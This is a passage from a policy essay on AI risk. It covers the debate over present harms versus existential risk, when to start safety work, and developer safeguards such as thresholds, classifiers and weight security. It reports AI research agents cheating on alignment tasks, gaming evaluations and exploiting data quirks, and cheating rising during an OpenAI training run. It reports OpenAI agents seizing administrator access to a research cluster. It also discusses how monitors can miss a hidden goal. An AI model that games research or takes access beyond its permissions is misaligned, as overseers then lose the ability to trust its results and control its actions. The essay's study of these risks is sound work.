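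Their argument could be right even if future risks are real and the people who warn of them are sincere. Legislators, journalists and donors can follow only a few subjects at once. If they focus on machines that might escape human control, they will naturally treat the people who build such machines as the experts, and people harmed by existing products will lose their place in the discussion. A rule for superhuman systems costs a company nothing until it builds one, whereas a rule on biased hiring software costs it money immediately. Warnings about enormous power can also attract investors and persuade governments that they must not fall behind.

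In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that alarm about existential risk drives investment in AI or gives executives their influence over policy. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. Executives have also dominated policy debates on tobacco and energy, usually by playing down the dangers. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs exist, since removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Uuk has a stake in the dispute because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter.

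Companies can benefit from a focus on either present harms or future risks. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said current problems deserved full attention and doubted the more futuristic predictions. A company has reason to prefer a debate about deepfakes if it fears limits on training, or about superintelligence if it fears lawsuits over existing products. Corporate motives therefore can't show which risks deserve attention.

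The opposite complaint is that present concerns crowd out preparation. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), for example, welcomed policymakers' move away from existential risk and advised them to spend most of their time on more urgent harms while resources were limited. It said there was "still plenty of time" because no evidence suggested that AI agents were close to matching even an ordinary technician at AI research. Fifteen months later, METR estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. Policymakers who had relied on that assurance to postpone a measure with a long lead time would have lost more than a year.

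### What people think after reading about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, one group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present dangers such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across topics.

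Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. Present harms scored higher than existential ones on capability and likelihood, and about the same on impact. The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines changed the ratings, compared with the control group.

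| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after correction for multiple tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
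| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

Only the May rating of impact hints at distraction, and the June experiment did not reproduce it. The 95% confidence interval for the June result, calculated from the published p-value, runs from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely among the Americans who took part. But half of the May participants were British and none of the June participants were, so the June experiment can't rule out an effect in Britain. The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its results support, since they show no consistent distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says more carefully that debate about distant dangers does not necessarily make people less alert to current ones.

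The design also made it easy for both concerns to rise together, because participants could rate both dangers highly, whereas a legislature with time for only one bill has to choose between them. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the findings as evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they leave open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the findings with those of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

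In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans to choose between messages about AI. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages from a list of 18 and asked which would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition, and which least likely. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk did worst, behind those about weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health. Google searches showed a similar pattern. Few people looked up "AI regulation" after the 2023 extinction statement or the Bletchley summit, but searches rose in August 2025, when the news covered suicides linked to chatbots.

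If warnings of extinction hold the public's attention so poorly, they are unlikely to draw much of it away from present harms. The results fit better with the opposite complaint, that attention to present harms takes from future risks. But the participants only said what would move them to act, and people in focus groups who worried about their jobs rarely saw political action as the answer. Two of the paper's authors work for the Seismic Foundation, and the paper advocates using everyday concerns to win support for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk.

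### Money and legislation

Lawmakers continued to address present harms after extinction became a prominent topic. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. In September 2024, Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed SB 1047, and California had no law on catastrophic risks from frontier models until the following year. Narayanan, who had once made the distraction argument, wrote in 2025 that he had been wrong. He thought campaigners on the two sides had often benefited from each other's work, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

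Some institutions have nevertheless shifted their focus. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but Bengio and colleagues dropped these subjects from the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier. They meant the report to complement the work of a United Nations panel with a broader remit, so the subjects may not have lost attention overall. The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk systems, which include software for hiring and credit decisions, but not its rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission said technical standards weren't ready, and the delay also suited companies that wanted lighter regulation, so future risks may not have distracted the EU from present harms, though it looks that way.

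Early grant records don't show money moving away from work on present harms either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's research institute, DAIR, $1 million over three years. In August 2023, after the extinction statement, it gave the institute $1.1 million over two. Ford's grants to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. But two recipients can't represent a whole field, and both might have received more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

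Funding AI safety can also take money from causes outside AI. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, also funds global health and farm animal welfare. If it gave less to AI safety, it might spend the difference on malaria prevention, which neither side of this dispute is discussing, rather than on reducing algorithmic bias.

### Small harms that add up

The two sides assume that present harms and catastrophes are separate. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, disputes this in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She uses "decisive risk" for a sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An "accumulative risk" builds up gradually, as many smaller disruptions weaken the institutions people rely on to recover from a crisis. Manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance, economic instability and violations of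 rights may each be survivable, but they can reinforce one another until a shock that a healthy society would have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

An illustrative calculation shows how this could happen without superintelligence. Suppose a severe shock, such as a cyberattack that disables the banks, has a 2% chance of occurring each year, and society has a 99% chance of recovering from it. The yearly risk of collapse is:

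2% × 1% = 0.02%

That comes to about 1% over fifty years. If fraud and fabricated news destroyed so much trust that the chance of recovery fell to 80%, the yearly risk would be 2% × 20%, or 0.4%, even with shocks no more frequent. The fifty-year risk would then be about 18%.

If Kasirzadeh is right, some work on present harms is also work on existential risk. But she doesn't show which harms weaken society enough to raise that risk, and nobody has measured how far AI fraud reduces a country's ability to recover from a crisis. Societies also adapt. Banks change their procedures and people become more suspicious of unexpected calls, so harms don't simply add up year after year. A fraud programme that claims to reduce existential risk therefore needs evidence for each step in the causal chain, just as a laboratory safety project does. Preventing a gradual collapse would also do little to stop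 a sudden takeover by a capable system, so her argument is no reason to abandon work on that danger.

### Measures that serve both aims

Work on future risks takes least from work on present harms when one measure addresses both. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that anger over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, liability rules and whistleblower protection, all of which could also help prevent a catastrophe. They warn that the anger could equally lead to age limits or parental controls, which would leave governments no better prepared for anything else. How much a measure helps with both aims also depends on its design.

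| Measure | Present harms | Future risks | Where the overlap ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Reveals patterns in scams or chatbot injuries | Gives warning of agents escaping control | A narrow definition of "incident" can exclude either kind |
| Outside audits | Can detect biased decisions | Can check for dangerous capabilities | Auditors need different skills for each |
| Liability | Compensates victims and makes carelessness expensive | Gives developers a reason to prevent disasters | No company could pay for the largest disasters |
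| Whistleblower protection | Helps staff report concealed injuries | Helps staff report concealed test results | Little help if staff don't know about the danger |
| Warning fraud victims | Prevents losses directly | Little effect | Mostly serves present victims |
| Protecting model weights from hostile states | Little effect on most current harms | Keeps dangerous models from being stolen | Mostly serves future safety |

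Some measures against future risks get in the way of reducing present harms. A company that monitors conversations may catch a person trying to build a weapon, but it also reads private messages from people seeking health advice. Banning open-weight releases would prevent an irreversible mistake, but outside researchers looking for bias would depend more on companies for access. More money can't remove these conflicts, so somebody has to decide how much privacy or openness to give up.

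Most other conflicts are over staff and budgets. A regulator with ten engineers who understand frontier models can't immediately hire ten more. If those engineers spend a week testing whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, they have one less week to examine hiring software, even if the law the regulator enforces covers both.

### Where the next dollar should go

Funders can best choose between two causes by comparing what the next dollar would achieve in each. A cause's total importance is a poor guide, because the most important problem may have no good projects left to fund.

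In 2025 an FBI programme warned 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment scams, 78% of whom didn't know they were being cheated. The FBI estimates that this saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each. It doesn't give the programme's cost, so the costs below are invented, as are all the figures for testing AI models.

Suppose a government has $40 million to spend in blocks of $10 million. The first block spent on fraud warnings reaches 2,000 victims and saves them $120 million. Each further block reaches half as many victims as the one before, because investigators find the easiest cases first. The government could instead test AI models for a danger that could cause $1 trillion in damage. The first block spent on testing lowers the probability of that disaster by 0.008 percentage points, which prevents an expected $80 million in damage, and later blocks lower it by less.

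| Block of $10 million | Losses prevented by fraud warnings | Average losses prevented by testing |
|---|---|---|
| First | $120 million | $80 million |
| Second | $60 million | $50 million |
| Third | $30 million | $30 million |
| Fourth | $15 million | $20 million |

The best plan is to buy two blocks of each, which prevents $310 million in losses. If the disaster has a 1% chance, its expected damage is $10 billion, more than ten times the AI-related losses reported to the FBI in 2025. A government that ranked the causes by how much damage they do would therefore spend everything on testing and prevent only $180 million in losses. Spending everything on fighting fraud would prevent $225 million.

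The answer depends on what the government already funds and on the estimates used. If the government has already paid for the first two blocks of fraud warnings, the next block would save $30 million, and the first block of testing is clearly better. If testing is only half as effective as assumed in the table, three blocks should go to fraud warnings and one to testing. If it is five times as effective, one block should go to fraud warnings and three to testing, and if it is ten times as effective, all four should go to testing. Jones's spending model implies that the whole budget for preventing catastrophe should be far larger, in which case the money could come from other public spending without cutting the fraud programme.

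Dollar figures leave out some harms. The FBI programme also referred 38 victims for suicide intervention, and a child whose classmates circulate a fake sexual image may lose no money. A government can give such harms extra weight, but it then has to do the same for the deaths a disaster would cause.

Measures that serve both aims can also miss out on funding when separate officials draw up the budgets. Suppose an audit law costs $10 million and prevents $70 million in present losses and, on average, $60 million in future losses. An official responsible only for fraud would rank it below the first block of warnings, and one responsible only for catastrophe would rank it below the first block of testing. Its combined benefit is $130 million, so a government that considered both aims would fund it first.

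## Which safety work to do early and which to leave until later

A government or funder that has decided how much to spend on future risks must also decide which work to fund first. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord gave one reason for leaving work until later and four for starting early. He assumed that most of the danger from AI lay 25 to 35 years ahead, much further away than many AI company leaders now expect.

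### Ord's five considerations

The reason for waiting is that people see distant problems less clearly, which Ord calls nearsightedness. Someone could spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then find that a different part of AI was more dangerous, that regulation would have helped more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Campaigners for AI legislation faced this problem until recently. Amodei (2026) recalls in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that nobody knew what form AI's largest effects would take, so it was hard to design the right policies even where people were willing to act. Anthropic and others therefore asked for measures that would keep options open or give early warning, such as transparency laws, export controls on chips and data on AI's effects on jobs.

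Ord's first reason for starting early is that a change of direction saves more work the sooner it happens. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* describes such a change in 2025 at Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies a model's internal activity to learn how it produces its answers. The team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models and towards safety problems on which it could measure its progress. Later evidence cast doubt on how researchers had been judging one popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, which is meant to split a model's activity into separate concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with ones whose core parts were left at random settings. Both did about equally well at picking out concepts such as sentiment, because among tens of thousands of components some will match a concept by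 chance. Teams that run such a check before adopting a tool can avoid years of misdirected work.

Skills are also worth more if people learn them early, since they can use them for longer. Government officials who start learning to use AI now, for example, will be better able to judge its advice when they have to rely on it. But MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that British and American civil servants doing sensitive work could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public.

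Recruiting more people to work on a problem takes time to produce results. Ord thought that an hour spent early on recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Suppose an experienced safety researcher gives up a year of research to train four newcomers, who become productive two years from now. If the danger is 25 years away, the newcomers can do a total of 92 years of work before it arrives. If it is three years away, they can do four years of work, and if it is two years away, they can do none. Donors to AI safety face this problem now, because their money has grown faster than the supply of trained researchers. Ord also warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

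Finally, some work consists of steps that must be done in order. Before auditors can inspect an AI company, for example, somebody has to write a standard and then train them to apply it. Hiring more people shortens this process only a little. Ord was least certain about this consideration, because the business examples he knew suggested a head start of a couple of years at most. That is a small part of 25 years, but it could be all the time available if dangerous capabilities arrive in 2028.

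In 2014 Ord thought it plausible that specific research was worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later, and that work on growing the field or setting its direction was worth ten times as much. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was credible or attract other scientists. His reasoning now supports doing much more direct research than it did then, because the dangers are probably closer and easier to see, and recruits have less time to make up for the effort spent training them.

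### Weighing relevance against lateness

The choice between starting now and waiting depends on two probabilities, that the work will still be relevant and that it will be finished in time. Let k be the chance that work started now will still be useful when the danger arrives. Let A be the chance that work started now is finished in time, and B the chance for work started in a year. If we assume that the later work is certain to be relevant, which favours waiting, starting now is better when:

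k × A > B, or k > B / A

In the earlier example of a measure that takes 18 months to build, A was 65% and B was 40%, so starting now is better if the work has more than about a 62% chance of remaining relevant. With progress half as fast, A was 85% and B was 72.5%, which raises the required chance to about 85%. The rule assumes people can do the work only once. If the work takes few resources, they can do it now and repeat it later if it becomes outdated.

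### Whether research on today's models carries over

Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to justify a pause, which implies that k was close to zero for alignment research then. But he calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong, so he expects a lot from an extra year or two now.

The swarm incident supports part of this argument, since researchers could hardly have studied such behaviour in models that couldn't act coherently as agents. But some research from that period has lasted. In 2023 Burns and colleagues introduced weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model teaches a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. They measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

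PGR = (strong model's score after weak teaching − weak model's score) / (strong model's best possible score − weak model's score)

A performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the strong model reaches its full ability. Anthropic still used this measure in 2026. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses three older proposals, from 2018, for helping people supervise work that is too hard for them to judge directly. One has AI systems debate each other, and Amodei co-wrote another. None has solved the problem, but researchers are still developing them.

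Legislators could also have used a pause to draft laws, and engineers could have begun the years of work needed to protect model weights from hostile states. But Amodei's account of policymaking suggests that legislators might not have drafted any, because most policymakers saw little need to act until AI's effects became visible.

Experiments on whether safety methods carry over to more capable models have had mixed results. One of the more successful methods is activation steering, in which researchers find a pattern in a model's internal activity that goes with a behaviour, then strengthen or weaken it while the model runs. *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) describes a method for transferring these patterns from models with up to a billion weights to much larger ones. For seven kinds of behaviour, including refusal and flattery, the transferred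 patterns usually performed within 5–10% of patterns made for the larger model. The paper's proposal that companies release small models for outsiders to study depends on such transfer being reliable. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) provides some support from a production model, citing Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering was more effective than complex methods.

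A weak-to-strong method that did very well on small models did not clearly improve a larger one. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to raise the performance gap recovered (PGR) on a pair of small open-weight models. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days. After another five days and 800 combined hours of work, the AI agents reached 0.97 on chat tasks, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but it gave no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. Anthropic noted that it had tested only one idea, with a simple scoring method. It also found that the agents tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were given.

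A follow-up, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, had better results. Claude looked for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and privacy violations. Its methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between a model's test scores and perfect ones. The best methods also worked on tests Claude hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

These experiments mostly compare models of different sizes, but a new generation may also be trained differently or have new abilities. All of the models were also weaker than people in important ways. Bowkis and colleagues warn that today's misaligned models are often easy to catch because they state their intentions in their written reasoning, which more capable models may not do. k is therefore low for a fix tuned to one model, higher for a general technique or a way of measuring success, and probably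 highest for people's skills, which DeepMind's interpretability team found still useful after it changed direction.

### How much time pacing would gain

Amodei's argument needs a delay of a year or two, and his present proposals may provide much less. He wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one, and Anthropic has committed to a trial period of 14 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Extrapolating from these two estimates suggests that a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months.

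Anthropic has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve weight security and alignment, according to Amodei's announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model, as did Gould and Bostock, so an error in it would affect both sets of estimates. The six weeks may still help protect the next model's weights, because engineers can finish the security work before the weights exist.

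Lifland doubts that even two years would be enough, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as quoted by Smith (2026) in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. As in Bostrom's calculation, the value of a delay depends on how much of the risk researchers can remove each year, which nobody has measured. There is a strong case that a year now would teach researchers more than a year in 2023, but only weak evidence that one year would be enough.

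### Leaving the work to later AI

If future AI can do safety research faster and more cheaply than people can, some of today's work may be wasted. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, for example, extra money spent on searching for drugs by hand today will help only until then. They also see little value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late in a period of rapid progress. But they identify three cases where waiting for superintelligence would be a mistake.

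A problem may arise before any AI can solve it. For example, a small group could use AI of intermediate ability to take over a country, and would then control any more powerful systems that came later. The opportunity to act may also disappear. The United States and China could agree today that whichever develops superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble on controlling everything, but once one of them had developed superintelligence, it would have no reason to make the agreement.

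Some work also takes a long time no matter how intelligent the advice people get. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Treaties take years to negotiate, and officials need time to learn. Suppose AI reaches the point where it makes research ten times faster, and a dangerous system arrives three months later. A research task that takes people 18 months would then take less than two months. But if six of those 18 months are spent on negotiation or construction that AI can't speed up, the task would take 7.2 months and finish too late.

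Alignment research is a special case because people can't rely on a safe superintelligence to work out how to make superintelligence safe. But developers could use weaker AI to study more capable successors. In its follow-up experiment, Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap between the early version's test scores and perfect scores, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not check whether the improvement would survive extensive further training, and its tests cover only some kinds of misalignment.

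AI agents that do research may also cheat. In Anthropic's first experiment, one agent was supposed to help a strong model learn from a weak one, but it told the strong model to ignore the weak one and choose the most common answer to each mathematics problem. In the follow-up, Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 records of the agents' work and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected in the first experiment and is cautiously optimistic that its monitor caught most of the cheating in the second.

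Bowkis and colleagues of the UK's AI Security Institute argue that AI could produce badly misleading safety research even without trying to sabotage it. Developers train models partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain are likely to be ones people don't notice. Some may be mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model being examined that it is in a test. Later experiments often expose such errors in other sciences, but in alignment people might discover one only after deploying a dangerous system.

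Doing many studies may not help if they share a weakness. Suppose a new model is secretly pursuing a goal of its own, and each of ten studies has a 50% chance of missing this. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten also rely on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that they all fail if it is. The chance that all ten miss the goal rises to just over 10%. Studies by copies of one AI model are especially likely to share weaknesses, and a monitor from the same family of models may share them too.

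In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) suggests starting with research that people can check by experiment or mathematical proof, then using the results to help automate the rest. A reader objected in a comment on the essay that companies can judge capabilities research by objective measures such as revenue, whereas alignment ultimately depends on fallible human judgment. AI might therefore speed up capabilities more than safety, however hard people try to prevent it.

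The prospect of automated research is a reason to change what people work on now. In a technical report on its first experiment, Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes and code from finished research projects and measuring how well they continue the work. Because the results are already known, people can check the agents' judgment. Researchers can build such tests now and will need them before they can safely delegate harder work.

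### Sorting six tasks

The table applies the rule for weighing relevance against lateness to particular tasks. It uses the same illustrative arrival dates as before, with an even chance that the dangerous capability arrives within 24 months. The lead times and the chances of staying relevant are also illustrative. The last two columns give the chance that the work is both ready in time and relevant.

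| Task | Lead time | Chance of staying relevant | Start today | Start in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | 24 months | 95% | 47.5% | 30% |
| Incident reporting | 12 months | 90% | 72% | 50% |
| Training auditors | 18 months | 85% | 55% | 40% |
| Interpretability: skills and general tools | 18 months | 80% | 52% | 40% |
| Interpretability: analysis of one future model | 6 months | 30% | 27% | 65% |
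| International verification: methods and talks | 30 months | 80% | 32% | At most 30% |
| International verification: exact limits | 6 months | 40% | 36% | 65% |
| Model-specific tests | 2 months | 20% | 19% | 75% |

Work on securing model weights should start now because it takes years and will be useful whatever the next model is like. Nobody can recover a stolen model, so starting late could cause permanent harm.

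Incident reporting should also start now. It's cheap, and officials can revise the form if its questions turn out to be wrong, but they can't collect reports that nobody made. Governments can begin before they agree on much else. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes steps by the White House to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China.

Training auditors is another task to start now, since AI can do little to shorten the time people need to gain experience. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access much like an employee's. What they learn about how a company works will remain useful after its current models are obsolete.

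Researchers should prepare for interpretability work now and finish it later. They can already train people, build general tools and test those tools on current models. Mapping a model in detail can wait, because the map may be of little use for the model's successor and later AI may be able to do much of the mapping.

International verification belongs in the same group. Inspectors need ways to monitor chips, and governments need to start talking while neither side knows who will be ahead. The exact limits on computing power can wait, because better training methods keep reducing how much is needed for a given ability. In the table, starting the preparation now is better by only about two percentage points, so this result depends heavily on the invented figures. But negotiators who start late can do little to catch up.

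Tests for a particular future model should wait until its developer knows what the model can do. They take little time to write, and a test written too early may measure the wrong abilities or end up in the model's training data. Developers still need to have staff and testing software ready, or the work will take much longer than the two months listed in the table.

If progress is slower and each arrival date is twice as far away, starting today and waiting a year are almost equally good for training auditors, and waiting becomes slightly better for interpretability skills. However, the calculation includes only what the work achieves once the danger arrives. Auditors and interpretability researchers can also find problems in the models people use in the meantime, which is a reason to train them now.

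## What AI developers can put in place now

AI developers can change their own procedures within months, so they can have many safety measures working long before a new law could take effect. They can act at several points, from planning a model's training to releasing it.

| Measure | Trigger | Who decides | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before training | Plans for a large training run | Company leaders, advised by safety staff | Staff time and a later start | The model becomes more capable than anyone forecast |
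| Capability threshold | A worrying test result, or tests that can't rule out danger | Company leaders | Stronger safeguards, sometimes a halt | Leaders dispute the result or change the threshold |
| Protection of model weights | Training a model worth stealing | Security staff and company leaders | Slower research | A state, an insider or the model itself gets through |
| Containment and monitoring | A capable model using software tools | Security and safety staff | Extra computing power | Staff leave some uses uncovered or miss a warning |
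| Review before internal and public release | A wider group of users | Company leaders | Delayed products | Tests miss the bad behaviour |
| Halt | A severe alert | Staff on duty, then company leaders | Lost research time | Nobody decides quickly enough |

### Before training

Developers can't test a model before it exists, but they can test smaller ones and prepare for the next to be more dangerous. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which borrows methods from aviation and nuclear power, recommends doing this work before the final training run, when it is least burdensome. If a company decides only after training that a model needs better security, the model could be stolen before that security is in place.

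By December 2025, OpenAI was assuming that any new model might pose what it calls a High risk, according to Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025). In August 2026, it held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm reinforces whatever scores well. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that staff would first use smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommended requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI acknowledged that it would be hard to make these documents as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations.

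An assessment can also go out of date as training continues. OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that helped produce one of its research models. Developers therefore have to repeat assessments during training.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, which describes how they will assess and manage severe risks. It usually contains if-then commitments, under which the company will have certain safeguards in place or stop if a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability fixed in advance. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended this approach in 2023, including that developers be ready to pause development if the safeguards were missing.

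The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches Critical needs them while it is still in development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

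A threshold has to be well below the dangerous level, because models improve between tests and while engineers build the safeguards. Suppose a company tests its models every three months and needs six months to build the safeguards. A model could then improve for nine months after the last test it passed. If its ability doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizon does, it grows about 5.7-fold in those nine months, so the threshold must be no higher than about 18% of the dangerous level. If its ability doubles every 210 days (about seven months), 40% would be low enough. The calculation is only illustrative, because nobody has shown that danger grows at the same rate as the time horizon.

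People can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) described a similar dispute that July about whether OpenAI had passed its own limits. OpenAI did not designate any model as Critical until September.

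### The biological safeguards of 2025

When Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, even though it had not established that the model needed them. Its framework required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Tests had clearly ruled this out for earlier models, but not for Opus 4. In one trial, people using the model scored about 2.5 times as high on plans for acquiring a biological weapon as people using only the internet. Anthropic explained its decision in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

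The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check questions and answers and block dangerous ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that, in tests, an earlier version cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model from 86% to 4.4%. That version increased the computing power needed by 23.7% and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests.

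Two months later, OpenAI treated its new ChatGPT agent as High risk in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Its safeguards included one system that picked out conversations about biology and a second that checked whether the answers were dangerous.

Both companies acted because they could not rule out danger, which is a much lower bar than proving that a model is dangerous. This was reasonable because the safeguards were a modest burden and the companies could remove them later, whereas the harm might have been irreversible. However, as models improve, companies can rule out less through testing, and a precautionary threshold eventually applies to every new model. That matters little if the threshold only requires a classifier, but a great deal if it requires a company to stop work.

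In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached it. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

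### Promises that companies weakened

Developers have changed their frameworks repeatedly, and several changes gave them more freedom. Anthropic's 2023 framework promised to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. In February 2026 the company dropped that promise, according to TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that stopping while competitors carried on would not help anyone. The new framework separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and requires regular public risk reports.

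The change was partly an improvement, because the reports made it easier for outsiders to check Anthropic's reasoning. But a risk report cannot replace a promise to stop. Later in 2026 Anthropic resumed some self-restraint with the 14-day trial wait and the six-week postponement of training, though both were much weaker than the original pledge.

OpenAI made a similar exception in April 2025, when it said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. According to Fortune, OpenAI also promised to "halt further development" of Critical models until it has "specified" safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. It could meet that condition long before building the safeguards, although OpenAI's safety framework separately requires safeguards during development. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise the framework again.

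### Protecting the weights

Developers need to protect a model's weights as soon as training produces something worth stealing. In 2025, Anthropic applied safeguards meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, which included requiring two people to approve access to the weights and limiting how fast data could leave its computers. In the month it applied them, Anthropic also narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered attacks by sophisticated insiders, such as employees who already had access to the systems that handled the weights.

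Such controls slow down research, because staff have to request access and wait for approval. A model can also get around them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, and OpenAI then isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible. RAND estimates that protection against the most capable states is still years away.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

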